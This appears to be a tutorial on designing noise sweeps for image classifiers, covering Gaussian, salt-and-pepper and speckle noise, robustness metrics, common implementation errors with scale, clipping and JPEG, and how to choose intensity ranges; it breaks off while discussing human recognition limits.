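# Testing image classifiers with Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise: how to design, run and compare noise sweeps

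## What a noise sweep measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as digits, bird species or plant diseases. Developers usually test it on clean images, but in practice low light adds grain and transmission errors leave stray black and white dots. A noise sweep imitates such faults by adding random noise to the same images at increasing intensities. The tester runs the classifier on every noisy copy and records what changes. Three types of noise are common. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, salt-and-pepper noise replaces a fraction of the values with black or white, and speckle noise makes larger random shifts where the image is brighter.

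Much of the current format of noise sweeps comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). It introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs damaged in fifteen ways (three of them noise) at five severity levels each.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image from CIFAR-10, a popular test set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, therefore has 3,072 values, and a 224-by-224 image has 150,528.

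The classifier, now almost always a neural network, turns this list into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the predicted class, and that probability is the confidence. For example, an output of 0.62 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.08 for "fox" is a prediction of "cat" with confidence 0.62. If the classifier is calibrated, predictions with this confidence are right 62% of the time, which can only be checked by comparing them with the true labels.

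In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) scale each image to the range 0 to 1, add the noise, clip values outside that range, round to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, and only then apply the normalisation used in training (subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation). The order matters because normalisation changes the scale of the pixel values. If it divides by 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added afterwards amounts to only 0.05 on the original scale.

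### A small sweep

The numbers in this table are invented. They are for a ten-class classifier tested on 1,000 images with Gaussian noise at five intensities. Each image gets ten noise draws per intensity, so each noisy row is based on 10,000 predictions.

| Intensity (standard deviation) | Accuracy | Flip rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 92.0% | – | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 91.6% | 1.5% | 0.92 |
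| 0.05 | 89.5% | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 80.3% | 15.6% | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 54.0% | 43.5% | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 21.0% | 78.5% | 0.66 |

Accuracy measures how often the classifier is right at a given noise intensity. The flip rate measures how often the noise changes the predicted class, whether or not the clean prediction was correct, so a tester can compute it without true labels.

Accuracy can fall by much less than the share of predictions that change. At an intensity of 0.02, accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, yet 1.5% of the predictions change. This could happen if 0.8% of the predictions went from right to wrong, 0.4% from wrong to right, and 0.3% from one wrong class to another. The drop in accuracy is the first figure minus the second, and the third doesn't affect it.

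Mean confidence helps show whether a user would get any warning of the classifier's errors. In the last row, the classifier is right about one time in five, but its mean confidence is 0.66. A user who trusted that figure would expect about two correct answers in three.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich formally define what the first two columns estimate, and a third quantity that no noise sweep estimates. Here, f(x) is the class the classifier predicts for image x, y is the true class, and P is the probability over test images.

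- **Corruption robustness** is the average, over corruptions c drawn from a set C, of P[f(c(x)) = y]. It is average accuracy on damaged images.
- **Perturbation robustness** is the average, over small perturbations ε drawn from a set E, of P[f(ε(x)) = f(x)]. It is the consistency of the prediction, with the clean prediction as the reference.
- **Adversarial robustness** is the minimum of P[f(x + δ) = y] over all changes δ whose size stays below a small budget b. It is accuracy when somebody picks the change in order to cause an error.

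Each accuracy in the table estimates corruption robustness for a set C with one member, Gaussian noise at that intensity. The flip rate is 1 minus perturbation robustness, at least in the upper rows, where the noise is small. At 0.40 the object may be hard to recognize, so a changed prediction is not a serious error. In the definitions, the probabilities of each c and ε approximate how often that damage occurs in the real world. A plain average over five intensities therefore assumes that all five are equally common, which will be true for few cameras.

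Perturbation robustness measures consistency, not correctness, so a program that labels every picture "cat" gets a perfect score. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, avoids this by counting only images that the model classified correctly before perturbation. It uses 100 random samples per image to estimate the probability that the prediction stays correct under random perturbation, and calls this probabilistic robustness. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines the same term as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. The two definitions agree on correctly classified images but can differ on the rest, so a reader of published figures has to check which images were counted.

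As printed, the adversarial definition puts the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means one change δ for the whole test set. In practice, attacks tailor a new change to each image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial robustness for this per-image case as the probability that the nearest misclassified point lies farther from the clean image than a given distance. Corruption robustness, in the paper's terms, depends instead on the volume of the errors, meaning how much of the noise distribution they fill.

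*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most robustness research concerns the worst case, so "robust" in a paper often refers to worst-case robustness, which a noise sweep does not test. A model can withstand random noise and still fail completely under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without adding noise or attacks. It reached 94.85% accuracy on clean images and kept 97.64% of its correct predictions under uniform random noise of radius 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a battery of attack algorithms, was 0.0%. Training with random noise raised the share of correct predictions kept under noise to 99.12%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0.0%.

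### Why random noise is so much weaker than a chosen change

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, d axes in all. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each predicted class, and the border between regions is the decision boundary. The smallest change that alters the prediction is a straight step, of length r, to the nearest point of that boundary. An attacker searches for this step, whereas random noise moves the image in an arbitrary direction. In a space with thousands of axes, almost every such direction is nearly parallel to the boundary.

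Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's d values shifts the image by a total distance of about σ√d, because the squares of the individual shifts add up. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the shift perpendicular to it affects whether the image crosses. That part is a single Gaussian quantity with standard deviation σ, however large d is. The noise therefore pushes the image across the boundary 1% of the time when the distance r to the boundary is about 2.33σ, and the total shift is then about √d/2.33 times r.

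Ford and colleagues calculate that if a linear classifier errs on 1% of Gaussian noise draws at σ = 0.1, its decision boundary is about 0.23 from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noise draw has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance. With only three values, the typical length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the √d factor also holds for nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks, as long as their boundaries curve little. For images of the size used with ImageNet, √d is about 400. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to several kinds of noise. They compared r with the smallest scale at which a given noise changes the predicted class with at least a set probability.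 If the boundary near the image fits between two parallel planes, the ratio of that scale to r is of order √d for Gaussian noise, provided the boundary has no special orientation. For sparse noise, their stand-in for salt-and-pepper, the ratio is slightly larger, of order √(2d ln d), when size is measured as the sum of the absolute changes.

Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, then used the same constant to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19, an older deep network, on 200 ImageNet images with good accuracy. They also tested Gaussian noise that affects only bright pixels and grows with their brightness, similar to speckle. Across 30,000 images, the ratio mostly stayed within the predicted range of ½√d to 2√d, but it rose above that for images with large white areas. They suggest this happens because white pixels are often background,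 so the noise is related to the directions that affect the network's classification.

The protection also depends on the noise being fully random. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can choose any change within a randomly selected 1% of the dimensions. This attacker needs a change only 10 times the minimum length, while fully random noise would need to be about 400 times the minimum.

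The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* concludes that fooling most networks in practical use takes noise of very large variance. That variance is very large compared with an attack, but random noise can still cause many errors. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 kept only 47.07% of its correct predictions once the radius of the random noise reached 0.12.

The same geometry explains how the network could improve under noise and still score zero under attack. An attack that can shift each of 3,072 values by 8/255 can move the image a distance of up to 1.74, several times the 0.23 in the example above. Noise tolerance can therefore grow considerably while the boundary stays within the attack's range. Error rates in noise are still linked to vulnerability to attack. Ford and colleagues found that, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest errors were mostly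 about as far away as the flat-boundary formula predicts from the networks' error rates in noise. So even a small error rate in a sweep is evidence that changes much smaller than the noise can cause errors.

It is still an open question why the boundary lies so close to ordinary images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked 192 networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. On the 0-to-1 scale, the attacks typically succeeded at mean squared errors between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻² for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before clipping. The attacks became easier as resolution rose. But real image classes fill too little of the space for the theorems on the inevitability of adversarial examples to apply to them. The paper does not settle whether geometry or network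 architecture is the cause.

### Three questions that need different designs

People run noise sweeps for different purposes, and a design that suits one can be useless for another. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, made the most important distinction, between a classifier and the learning algorithm that produces it. A company that sells blood-cell sorters needs one good classifier to build into the instrument, while a company that sells a mail program that keeps learning to filter junk needs a good algorithm, because every customer will end up with a different classifier.

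A noise sweep can test whether one trained model is fit for a known camera. Retraining the model would not help a buyer judge the copy on sale, so the uncertainty in the result comes from the choice of test images and the noise draws. Above all, the tester needs to know the camera's noise type and intensity, because accuracy can fall sharply from one severity level to the next. *AgroVisNet* (2026) includes a sweep of this kind on a frozen plant-disease classifier with 99.57% accuracy on clean images. Under additive noise, it scored 97.11% at severity level 2, 67.33% at level 3 and 20.16% at level 5. A grower whose camera produces noise like that of level 2 can use the classifier, but at level 3 about one diagnosis in three is wrong. An average over the five levels would not show the accuracy at either level.

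**Is method A better than method B?** The same training method gives a somewhat different network each time, because the initial weights and often the order of the data are random. Dietterich concludes that a test of algorithms has to run each algorithm several times and measure how much the results vary. With only one network per method, you can't tell whether a difference comes from the method or from chance in training, no matter how many noise draws you use. Every network should also be tested on the same corrupted images, as in Cohen and Gilmore, so that none gets an easier set. For this question, the camera matters less and a wide range of noise intensities matters more, because one method may do better under light noise and worse under heavy noise.

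**Which noise type hurts a model most?** One trained model is enough to test this, but the noise types need a common scale, because a standard deviation of 0.1 and a replaced fraction of 0.1 do different amounts of damage. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) sets its levels partly by perceived degradation, and its "strong" level pairs Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 with salt-and-pepper noise at a replaced fraction of 0.2. On a mid-grey pixel, with values clipped to the range 0 to 1, the mean squared error is then about 0.13 for the Gaussian noise and 0.05 for the salt-and-pepper noise. If a model did worse under the Gaussian noise at that level, the larger error alone might explain it.

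## Generating Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise

Each noise type is a rule for changing one pixel value x, scaled from 0 to 1. A program applies the rule to every value in the image, drawing a new random number each time.

- Gaussian: x′ = clip(x + n), where n comes from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- Salt-and-pepper: x′ = 0 with probability p/2, x′ = 1 with probability p/2, and x′ = x otherwise. The intensity p is the total probability of replacement.
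- Speckle: x′ = clip(x + x·n), with n as for Gaussian noise.

The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The table gives the typical change before clipping (one standard deviation) for a dark, a mid-grey and a bright pixel. It includes shot noise, which comes from counting photons and which people often confuse with speckle.

| Noise | Dark, x = 0.1 | Mid-grey, x = 0.5 | Bright, x = 0.9 |
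|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |
| Speckle, σ = 0.2 | ±0.02 | ±0.10 | ±0.18 |
| Shot, 50 photons at full brightness | ±0.04 | ±0.10 | ±0.13 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.1 | 5%: −0.1; 5%: +0.9 | 5%: −0.5; 5%: +0.5 | 5%: −0.9; 5%: +0.1 |

Gaussian noise shifts all three pixels by the same typical amount, but a shift of 0.1 is enough to double the dark pixel's value or reduce it to zero. At p = 0.1, salt-and-pepper noise leaves 90% of the values unchanged and sets the rest to 0 or 1. Its average absolute change is p/2 at any brightness, because pepper changes a dark pixel only slightly while salt changes it a lot, and the reverse holds for a bright pixel. It also moves average brightness towards mid-grey, from 0.1 to 0.14 and from 0.9 to 0.86 at p = 0.1.

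### Where each type comes from

Gaussian noise imitates the grain that a camera's electronics add. *VITA* (2022) attributes it to lighting conditions and the temperature of the device, and Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light. Electronics produce many small, independent disturbances whose sum roughly follows a bell curve, which is the usual justification for the Gaussian formula.

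Salt-and-pepper noise imitates pixel values that fail completely. *VITA* lists bit errors in transmission and errors in converting the sensor's signal into numbers as causes, and Cohen and Gilmore add dead pixels. The formula only roughly imitates these faults. A dead pixel stays in the same place in every picture, while the formula picks new places each time. A flipped bit changes a value by a power of two, so 100 can become 101 or 228 depending on which bit flips. In a compressed file, one wrong bit can spoil a whole block of pixels.

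Speckle comes from coherent waves, such as laser light and radar. When these waves bounce off a rough surface, they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, which multiplies the brightness of the scene by a random factor (1 + n in the formula). *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (Akbiyik, 2019) gives radar images and laser illumination as the typical cases. It notes that speckle can follow various distributions and assumes a Gaussian one. That assumption fails at high noise levels. At σ = 0.6, the benchmark's strongest setting, 1 + n is negative for about 5% of values, which clipping turns black. Daylight and lamplight are not coherent, so for an ordinary camera a speckle sweep is mostly a stress test.

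Ordinary cameras produce shot noise in every picture. Light arrives as separate photons, so a pixel that should collect 100 of them collects about 100 ± 10, and one that should collect 10,000 collects about 10,000 ± 100. Shot noise grows with the square root of brightness, whereas speckle grows in proportion to it, so if brightness rises fourfold, shot noise doubles and speckle quadruples. As a share of the signal, shot noise falls from 10% at 100 photons to 1% at 10,000, while speckle stays at the same percentage. The two are easy to confuse because both are stronger in bright areas and leave a black pixel black.

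### How real camera noise differs

A common model of raw sensor data combines shot noise with Gaussian noise from the electronics. At brightness x, the noise variance is a·x + b, where a sets the shot noise and b is the part that doesn't depend on brightness. *Learning Camera-Aware Noise Models* (2020) uses this model and notes that, for a given camera, a and b are proportional to the digital gain, which closely follows the ISO setting. Photographers raise the ISO to get a usable picture from less light. With one-sixteenth of the light, shot noise is four times as large relative to the picture.

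The camera then processes the signal, usually with steps that include noise reduction, white balance and colour grading (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*). Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. This makes the noise in adjacent pixels similar, whereas all three formulas generate it independently at each pixel. Noise reduction tends to remove fine grain and leave coarser blotches, and JPEG compression changes the pattern again.

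Cameras apply a tone curve, roughly x to the power 1/2.2, that brightens the shadows. The curve stretches dark values the most, which nearly cancels the square-root growth of shot noise with light. In the finished image, shot noise differs by only about 23% between a pixel that receives 1% of full light and one that receives 100%. Plain Gaussian noise therefore imitates shot noise in a finished photograph better than sensor physics alone would suggest. The benchmark's shot-noise function draws photon counts from the finished pixel values, so it puts too little noise in the shadows.

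Research on removing noise from photographs (denoising) showed early on that these differences matter. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) used four consumer cameras, from a smartphone to a full-frame model. It found that several methods did worse on real noise than BM3D, a classic denoising algorithm, although researchers had presumed them better because of tests with synthetic Gaussian noise. *Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2019) also reported that neural denoisers that did very well on synthetic noise did not beat BM3D on real data. Denoisers have changed since then, but the same mismatch between synthetic and real noise could also change how classifiers rank.

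Adding the noise before the camera processes the image is more realistic. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) does this in RAW-Bench, a benchmark that simulates sensor noise and other faults in raw camera data. RAW-Bench covers object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), not classification, and adding noise this way requires raw files, which most image collections lack.

### Evidence linking synthetic and real noise

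There is little direct evidence that accuracy under synthetic noise predicts accuracy under real sensor noise. In the closest test, Baek and colleagues showed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of them, varying the ISO, shutter speed, aperture and room light. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (a deeper version of ResNet-18) with simple colour changes, and it scored 51.7% on ImageNet-C and 50.4% on the real captures. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that train on heavily altered images, raised the ImageNet-C score to 57.4% but lowered the score on the real captures to 49.1%.

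This result is limited evidence about noise, because ImageNet-C also covers blur, weather and compression, and the real captures vary in brightness as well as grain. The 1.3-point loss is small enough that another training seed might reverse it. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 that combined the same two methods with a larger pretraining set scored 61.4% on the captures with manual settings, against 50.2% for a plain ResNet-50. The larger pretraining set may account for that gain, but the methods could have contributed.

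A tester could get closer to an answer by comparing captures of similar brightness from that dataset. For example, ISO 250 at 1/4 second and f/9 gives nearly the same brightness as ISO 16,000 at 1/1000 second and f/5. The sensor receives about 1/77 as much light with the second group of settings, so shot noise is almost nine times as strong relative to the picture. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) adds 192,000 pictures of objects that emit no light, rather than of a screen.

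Other studies compare synthetic and real corruptions more broadly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that segment street scenes, with bad weather and darkness as the real corruptions. It found correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between models' mean class accuracy under synthetic corruptions and under real ones, and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reasonable proxy. In contrast, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that, for the classifiers of its time, methods that helped against synthetic perturbations brought little or no consistent improvement on real data. Neither study's real data isolated sensor noise.

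Someone who needs results for a particular camera should therefore measure its noise. They can photograph a flat grey card several times at each of several brightness levels, then compute how much each pixel varies between shots in the finished image files. They can then choose the formula and intensity that best match the measurements.

### The reference code and its variants

The code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released with their benchmark is the nearest thing to a standard implementation. The Python package YAMLE contains an adapted copy. In that copy, the Gaussian function divides the image by 255, adds a separate random number to every value in every colour channel, clips the result to the range 0 to 1 and multiplies by 255. The speckle function does the same, but multiplies each random number by the pixel value before adding it. For salt-and-pepper noise, which the benchmark labels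 "impulse noise", the code calls a function from the image-processing library scikit-image.

Two programs can use the same name for noticeably different image corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied two implementations of "Gaussian blur" to the same photograph and found that their severity levels did not correspond. They report similar inconsistencies for noise. Even within YAMLE's implementation, the noise at a given severity level depends on image size. Level 5 Gaussian noise means σ = 0.38 for large images but 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

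### Scale, units and normalisation

The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is meaningful only relative to the scale of the pixel values. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) varied σ from 10 to 100, which fits the 0-to-255 scale and corresponds to 0.04 to 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to values between 0 and 255 is a hard mistake to notice, because rounding removes the noise and the model appears perfectly robust.

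Another common mistake is to confuse the variance with the standard deviation, which is its square root. The Gaussian and speckle options in scikit-image take a variance, so a tester who wants σ = 0.1 and enters 0.1 gets σ = 0.316, more than three times the intended value. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) reports noise with a "variance" between 0.001 and 0.050, but its description of the noise function mixes up the two terms. If the numbers are variances, σ runs from 0.03 to 0.22. If they are standard deviations, the weakest noise has a σ of about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Akbiyik states clearly that the intensities are variances, so Gaussian noise of 0.2 in that paper has σ = 0.45.

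Noise added after normalisation is too weak. The usual ImageNet normalisation divides the red channel by 0.229, so noise with σ = 0.1 added afterwards has a σ of only 0.023 on the original scale. It would need σ = 0.44 to match noise with σ = 0.1 added before normalisation.

Adding speckle or salt-and-pepper noise after normalisation changes its character as well as its strength. Normalised values are centred on the average brightness, so speckle leaves pixels of average brightness unchanged and alters black ones. With σ = 0.2, a black red-channel value shifts by about 0.10 on the original scale, when it should not change. Salt-and-pepper noise produces grey dots instead of black and white ones, because a normalised value of 0 is a mid-grey (0.485 in the red channel) and a normalised value of 1 is a light grey (0.714).

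### Colour channels and resizing

In a colour image, the program can replace a pixel's three values separately or together. If it replaces each value separately with probability p = 0.1, all three survive with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the noise affects about 27% of the pixels and turns most of those into coloured dots. If it replaces whole pixels with the same probability, it affects 10% of them, and all the dots are black or white. Both versions replace 10% of the values. The reference code works per channel, and so does *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), where a probability of 1/100 per value affects about 3% of the pixels. Akbiyik defines the noise by pixels that are completely black or white. A paper that reports only "10% salt-and-pepper noise" could mean either version, or even 10% salt plus 10% pepper, which doubles the share of values replaced.

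Gaussian noise has the same two versions. Separate random numbers for each channel give coloured grain, while a shared number makes the whole pixel lighter or darker. If the program later converts the image to greyscale, it averages the channels, which partly cancels independent noise. With the usual weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue), σ = 0.1 becomes 0.067. Cohen and Gilmore avoid this for greyscale images by copying the image into three identical channels, adding the noise and keeping only one channel.

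Resizing also averages neighbouring pixels. If independent noise is added and the image's width and height are then halved by averaging 2 by 2 blocks of pixels, the noise in each new value is the mean of four random numbers, so σ halves. Other filters reduce σ by different amounts. The bilinear filter in Pillow, a widely used Python image library, averages over 4 by 4 pixels when it halves an image, which cuts σ from 0.1 to 0.031. Nearest-neighbour resizing picks one pixel instead of averaging, so σ stays at 0.1.

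Shrinking an image after adding noise also changes how salt-and-pepper noise looks. At p = 0.1 per value, a 2-by-2 block contains at least one replaced value 34% of the time, so averaging each block turns sparse, extreme dots into more frequent, fainter ones. The program should resize and crop each image to the classifier's input size before adding noise, so that every image has noise of the stated intensity.

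This kind of detail can go wrong in well-known software. TensorFlow distributes its own version of the benchmark, and the notes for version 3.1.0 list fixes to the file encoding and to the order of cropping and resizing. Results from an earlier version may come from different images.

### Clipping, rounding and file formats

Clipping is necessary because no image file can hold a value below black or above white, but it makes the noise asymmetric. On a black pixel, clipping removes the negative shifts and keeps the positive ones, so the pixel brightens by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.1, black areas become 0.04 brighter on average, white areas become 0.04 darker, and the image loses contrast. Clipping also reduces the standard deviation of the noise on a black pixel to 0.58σ.

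At high intensities, clipping also affects mid-grey pixels. With σ = 0.38, about 19% of them end up fully black or fully white. Becker and colleagues measured the strength of the benchmark's noise on everyday photographs using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is given in decibels and falls as the mean squared error rises. The strongest Gaussian noise gave a PSNR of 10.6 decibels, whereas σ = 0.38 without clipping would give 8.4, so clipping removed roughly 40% of the mean squared error.

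If a program stores noisy pixel values as 8-bit whole numbers without clipping them first, values above 255 wrap around, so 250 + 10 becomes 4. A slightly brightened white pixel turns almost black, and even mild Gaussian noise fills bright areas with dark pixels that look like pepper noise.

Rounding to 256 levels matters only when the noise is very weak, because one level is 0.0039 on the 0-to-1 scale. At σ = 0.001, rounding to the nearest level leaves about 95% of the values unchanged. Rounding down changes half the values, because any negative shift, however small, lowers the value by a full level. Cohen and Gilmore round down, but this makes little difference because their weakest Gaussian noise has σ = 0.08. In denoising research, *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* notes that rounding the noisy values can significantly change how methods compare.

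Saving the noisy images as JPEGs can have a far larger effect. JPEG discards fine detail and usually stores colour at reduced resolution, which smooths the colour differences that per-channel noise creates between neighbouring pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so all its Gaussian-noise images also have some compression damage.

Ford and colleagues compared those files with the same corruptions applied in memory. They tested InceptionV3, an older convolutional network, after training it with Gaussian noise. At the highest severity level of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the images. The JPEG files also made the training look less useful. Averaged over the five severity levels, the noise-trained network scored 67.5% in memory, compared with 40.3% for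 an ordinary one, but on the JPEGs the scores were 40.3% and 36.6%. Its training noise was never compressed, which may be why it lost so much more accuracy than the ordinary network.

ImageNet-C's creators strongly prefer the released JPEGs because then everyone tests on identical files (see their code instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* page). Those files are the right choice for comparing a model with published ImageNet-C scores. For a new sweep, it is better to keep the images in memory or save them in a lossless format such as PNG, so that the results reflect only the noise. If the real camera saves JPEGs, the tester can run the sweep with and without JPEG compression and report the results separately.

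### Why speckle barely changes MNIST digits

MNIST is a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, with light strokes on a black background. Speckle noise multiplies its random number by the pixel value, so black pixels stay at 0 for any σ. Only the strokes change, and because most stroke pixels are nearly white, clipping removes about half of the shifts in the strokes.

The pixel values in MNIST have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, so the average of their squares is about 0.112. Before clipping, the root-mean-square change from speckle is σ times the square root of that average, or about a third of σ. Inverting the images, so that the digits are black on white, raises the change to 0.92σ, almost three times as much at the same noise setting.

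Shot noise also leaves black pixels unchanged. Mu and Gilmer (2019) include shot noise and impulse noise in MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption. Cohen and Gilmore measured an average change per pixel of 0.0425 for its shot noise and 0.0849 for its impulse noise, although the shot noise matches the highest of the benchmark's five standard levels and the impulse noise only the fourth. Cohen and Gilmore also tested noise well above the standard range. Every network's accuracy fell close to chance under the strongest Gaussian and impulse noise, but the strongest shot noise left the digits recognisable even though it broke up their strokes.

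High accuracy on MNIST under speckle is weak evidence of robustness because the noise leaves most of each image unchanged. The same is true of other images with large black areas, such as many X-rays and astronomical images.

### Checks before running a sweep

Most of these mistakes show up on a flat grey image. The tester sends an image with every value at 128 (about 0.5) through the whole pipeline, stopping just before the classifier. They then undo the normalisation, subtract the original grey and compute the standard deviation of what remains. With 224 by 224 pixels and three channels, the estimate is accurate to about 0.2%. The table lists what different mistakes produce when the tester requests Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

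| Measured standard deviation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0.100 | None: the noise is correct |
| 0.28 | The function took 0.1 as a variance (0.316 before clipping) |
| 0.067 | Conversion to greyscale after adding colour noise |
| 0.050 or 0.031 | Resizing to half size after adding the noise |
| 0.023 | Noise added after ImageNet normalisation |
| 0.010 | The tester entered the variance where the function expects σ |
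| 0 to 0.002 | Noise of 0.1 on the 0-to-255 scale, which rounding removed or distorted |

A few more checks catch the remaining errors:

- Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 should change 10% of the values on the grey image, half to 0 and half to 1. The share of pixels with any change should be 27% for per-channel noise and 10% for whole-pixel noise. Any other shade of grey or colour value points to resizing, JPEG compression or noise added after normalisation.
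- On three flat images with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, weak noise should have standard deviations in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 for speckle, 1 : 1.4 : 1.7 for shot noise and 1 : 1 : 1 for Gaussian noise.
- Speckle should leave a black image black. If grain appears, the program is adding the noise after normalisation.
- On a white image, weak Gaussian noise should never produce a black value. If it does, the values are wrapping around.
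- On a black image, Gaussian noise should raise the average by 0.4σ. An average near zero means that the program doesn't clip.
- After saving and reloading, a noisy image should match the original array exactly. Any difference comes from compression or rounding.
- At zero intensity, clean images sent through the noise code should give exactly the same predictions as the ordinary test.

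## Choosing the range and spacing of intensities

A noise sweep shows only the part of a classifier's decline that its intensities cover. If the weakest noise already lowers accuracy by ten points, the tester can't see where the loss began. If accuracy is still 90% under the strongest noise, a fragile model and a robust one may look the same. The tester has to choose the weakest level, the strongest level and the spacing between them, and each choice can change which model ranks higher.

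### Where to start and stop

Four common ways to set the endpoints are to measure the noise on the intended camera, to stop where people can no longer recognise the object, to continue until accuracy reaches chance, and to reuse the levels of an existing benchmark.

If a classifier will work with one known camera, that camera's measured noise can set the range. The grey-card test from the previous section gives a standard deviation for each combination of lighting and ISO setting. The quietest and noisiest combinations in normal use become the endpoints, and one or two stronger levels show how much margin the classifier has. A few outliers shouldn't set the limits. Hasan and Peng (2026) kept the synthetic rain and snow in *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for crowd-counting models, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of what they measured in real photographs of bad weather. The same rule would work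 for camera noise.

Ranges chosen for an application can be much milder than those in the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. Hasan and Peng use Gaussian noise with σ = 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050, while ImageNet-C starts at σ = 0.08, or about 20 of the 256 brightness levels. *iSight* (2026), which tests a model that assesses stained tissue samples, applies salt-and-pepper noise to 1, 2, 5 and 8% of the pixels, while ImageNet-C goes up to 27% of the values.

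Even mild noise can raise error substantially. Hasan and Peng's Gaussian noise raised the counting error by an average of 82% across 26 models, four datasets and all three noise levels, the fourth-largest rise among 23 corruptions. One likely reason is that heads in a crowd are small, so the noise has few pixels over which to average out. In one of the datasets, neighbouring heads are typically 17 pixels apart.

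Results from a camera-based range can't be compared with published scores. Two good models may also lose no accuracy anywhere in the range, which is good for a buyer but doesn't help a researcher decide which training method is better.

The limit of human recognition is a popular upper endpoint because it seems unfair to count an error when the image no longer shows the answer. MNIST-C used an early version of this rule. For each corruption, Mu and Gilmer chose one severity that lowered the accuracy of the networks of the time but left the digit readable, judging readability by eye. The choice depended on which networks they had, and one fixed level can affect two networks very differently, even on the same digits. Under MNIST-C's impulse noise, their own simple convolutional network still classified 95.2% of the digits correctly, but an ordinary convolutional network that Cohen and Gilmore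 tested in 2026 scored only 41.7%.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing concepts out of a vision model's internal representations, excluded severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. In its test of CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. The largest drop came at level 5, so the exclusion removes the images on which models differ most from their clean performance. It also seems too strict for Gaussian noise, because most of the level 5 photographs must still have contained enough information to identify the object. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network classified 57% of them correctly among 1,000 classes when the images were not JPEG-compressed.

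A tester can measure the human limit instead of judging it by eye. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, recruited 7,718 participants online. Each saw one image at a time for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images, covering 14 types of corruption, and 50,000 on clean ones. As the corruption increased, their accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it.

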